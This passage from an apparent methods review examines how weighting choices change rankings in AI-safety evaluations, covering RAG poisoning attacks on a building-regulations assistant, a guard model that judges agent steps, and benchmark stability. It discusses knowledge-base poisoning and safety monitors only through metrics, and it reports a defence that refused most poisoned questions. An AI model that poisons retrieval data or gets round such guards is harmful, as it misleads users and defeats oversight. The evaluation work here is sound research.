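| B2 | 27.9 | 26.8 | 27.7 |
| PoisonedRAG | 23.0 | 22.2 | 29.2 |
| B1 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 |
| AuthChain | 18.8 | 19.4 | 27.2 |

FORGE stays first because it has the highest rate on every claim type except factual claims, where B2 beats it by 0.1 points. The order of the rest depends on the weights. PoisonedRAG and B1 tie when every type counts equally, and PoisonedRAG passes B2 under the exponential weights, which favor attacks that spread causal claims.

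The choice of judge matters about as much. When seven language models judged the same ten runs, their scores ranged from 23.8% to 28.2%, a wider gap than the 2.4 points between PoisonedRAG and B1.

### Severity weights with little room to work

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports attacks on a system that answers questions about British building rules by retrieving passages from official documents. Each wrong answer on the 150 test questions counts 3 if the question concerns life safety, such as the width of an escape stair, 2 if it concerns compliance or property, and 1 otherwise. On average, these severity weights raised the error rate by about 4% in relative terms.

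That sounds like evidence that severity hardly matters, but the design allowed only a small increase. The weights of the 150 questions add up to 386. If every error fell on a life-safety question, the ratio of the weighted to the unweighted error rate would be

$$\frac{3/386}{1/150} = \frac{3 \times 150}{386} \approx 1.17.$$

The weights could therefore have added at most about 17%. The limit is this low because 93 of the 150 questions (62%) are life-safety questions, which have the top weight. This makes the average weight 2.57. Steeper weights of 9, 3 and 1 would raise the limit to 36%, and counting only the life-safety questions would raise it to 61%. With the original weights, a test set with equal numbers of questions at each level would have allowed 50%.

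Within that limit, weighting had a small effect because errors fell on severe and less severe questions at similar rates. In 87 of 95 runs, the 95% interval for the difference between the weighted and unweighted error rates included zero. The weights are also unreliable. A second, blind rating of the questions matched the original on only 91 of 150, which is not far above chance (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

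The thesis covers a single question-answering system, so it can't show whether severity weights would reorder models. It does rank eight combinations of defenses, and that ranking depends heavily on the weight given to refusals. A retrieval filter combined with a checker that withholds unconfirmed answers reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, but it refused 77% of the poisoned questions. The filter alone had an ASR of 2.3% and refused none. If a refusal is at least 3% as bad as a successful attack, the filter alone is better. The combination looks best by ASR because ASR gives refusals zero weight, but it answered only 19% of the poisoned questions correctly, compared with 86% for the filter alone.

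### Counting steps or whole interactions

The choice to count steps or whole interactions is also a weighting choice. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examines a guard, a model that decides whether each step an agent proposes is safe. The test data contain 731 steps from 197 interactions. Harmful interactions average 7.29 steps and harmless ones 1.65, so harmful interactions are only 37% of the interactions but supply 72% of the steps.

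The guard's F1 score combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of harmful cases it catches. It fell from .902 when every step counted equally to .719 when every interaction counted equally. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless cases, rose slightly. The middle column below shows the F1 score of a useless guard that flags everything.

| Equal weight for each | F1, guard | F1, flagging everything | Balanced accuracy, guard |
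|---|---|---|---|
| Step | .902 | .836 | .754 |
| Interaction | .719 | .535 | .776 |

The published figures imply that the guard caught about 97% of harmful cases under either weighting. It wrongly flagged about 46% of harmless cases when weighted by step and 42% when weighted by interaction. Weighting by interaction therefore makes the guard look slightly better and almost triples its lead over the useless guard. F1 still fell because this weighting counts harmless cases more heavily, and this guard makes most of its mistakes on them.

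Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed the weighting for one guard, but the same change could reverse a ranking. Suppose a second, more cautious guard catches 80% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, whether cases are counted by step or by interaction. Its F1 score would be lower than the real guard's by step (.870 versus .902) but higher by interaction (.811 versus .719).

Whether to count steps or interactions depends on the purpose. An operator who pays a person to review each flagged step might prefer to count steps, while one who wants to know how many customers' tasks go wrong should count interactions. The same choice arises with ASRs when several attempts share a conversation, as in Cisco's data.

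### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Stability under new weights can mean that some models are better all round, or only that the components measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a rating has two attack types, and the models' rates on them follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The chance that one of two randomly chosen models dominates the other is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

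With two types of weakness, the chance that a pair of models keeps its order under every reweighting is 50% when the types are unrelated and 86% when their correlation is 0.9. With $k$ unrelated types, the chance is $2^{1-k}$, which is 25% for three types and 0.2% for ten.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied seven general machine-learning benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. Benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more about the order of the models had overall rankings that shifted further after changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding irrelevant models. These changes differ from reweighting, but the cause is similar. When tasks disagree, the overall order depends on how the benchmark combines their results.

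Switching from scores to ranks doesn't avoid this. In *What are the Best Systems?* (2022), Colombo and colleagues proposed combining the rankings from each task because averaging scores on different scales can mislead. On more than 270,000 scores, mostly from language tasks, their method led to different conclusions about the best systems than averaging did. They considered it more robust, and it does remove the problem of scale, but it doesn't prevent the kind of reversals that Gordienko and colleagues later found in rankings built from ranks.

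High correlation between tests doesn't guarantee a stable winner either. Random weights often changed the winner on the Open LLM Leaderboard, even though its six tests overlapped heavily. The leading models were probably so close that small differences between the tests decided their order. Correlation tends to keep strong models ranked above weak ones, but few buyers need help telling those apart.

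A stable order is most informative to a buyer when other models rank differently on each component but the leader stays first. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in Cisco's study, where scores on the two attack types were only weakly correlated. The same model ranked 19th on the drone benchmark at the default weights, so its all-round strength in Cisco's tests didn't carry over to a test that also scores safe actions and tool use.

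### Choosing alternatives that could change the result

These benchmarks mostly tested mild changes to their own weights. In the drone tests, every component had between 20% and 50% of the weight. With 80% on security and 10% on each of the other two, Granite would come second, just behind GPT-5.2 Chat, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would drop out of the top ten. Few operators would want those weights, since Granite never lands the drone. But the result shows how much the reported stability depends on the range of weights tested. It is also a reason to separately test a rule that limits how far a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another.

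Four of FORGE's five alternative sets of weights either keep the original order of importance or treat claims or types equally. The fifth uses inverse-frequency weights, which Pan and colleagues derived from the attack's results rather than from a view about which claims do more harm. Nobody tested weights for a reader who cares most about false facts.

The building-regulations thesis registered its severity comparison before the first attack, so the small effect wasn't chosen from several results for convenience. Registration can't fix a test whose results can't change much, however. The thesis also reported the 17% limit, without which a reader could easily have taken the 4% as proof that severity makes no difference.

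Ferrag et al. and Ba et al. both published their component scores, which is more useful than adding a few more alternative weightings because readers can reweight the scores themselves with almost no effort. Running enough attacks to tell whether a lead of 0.018 is real takes much more work.
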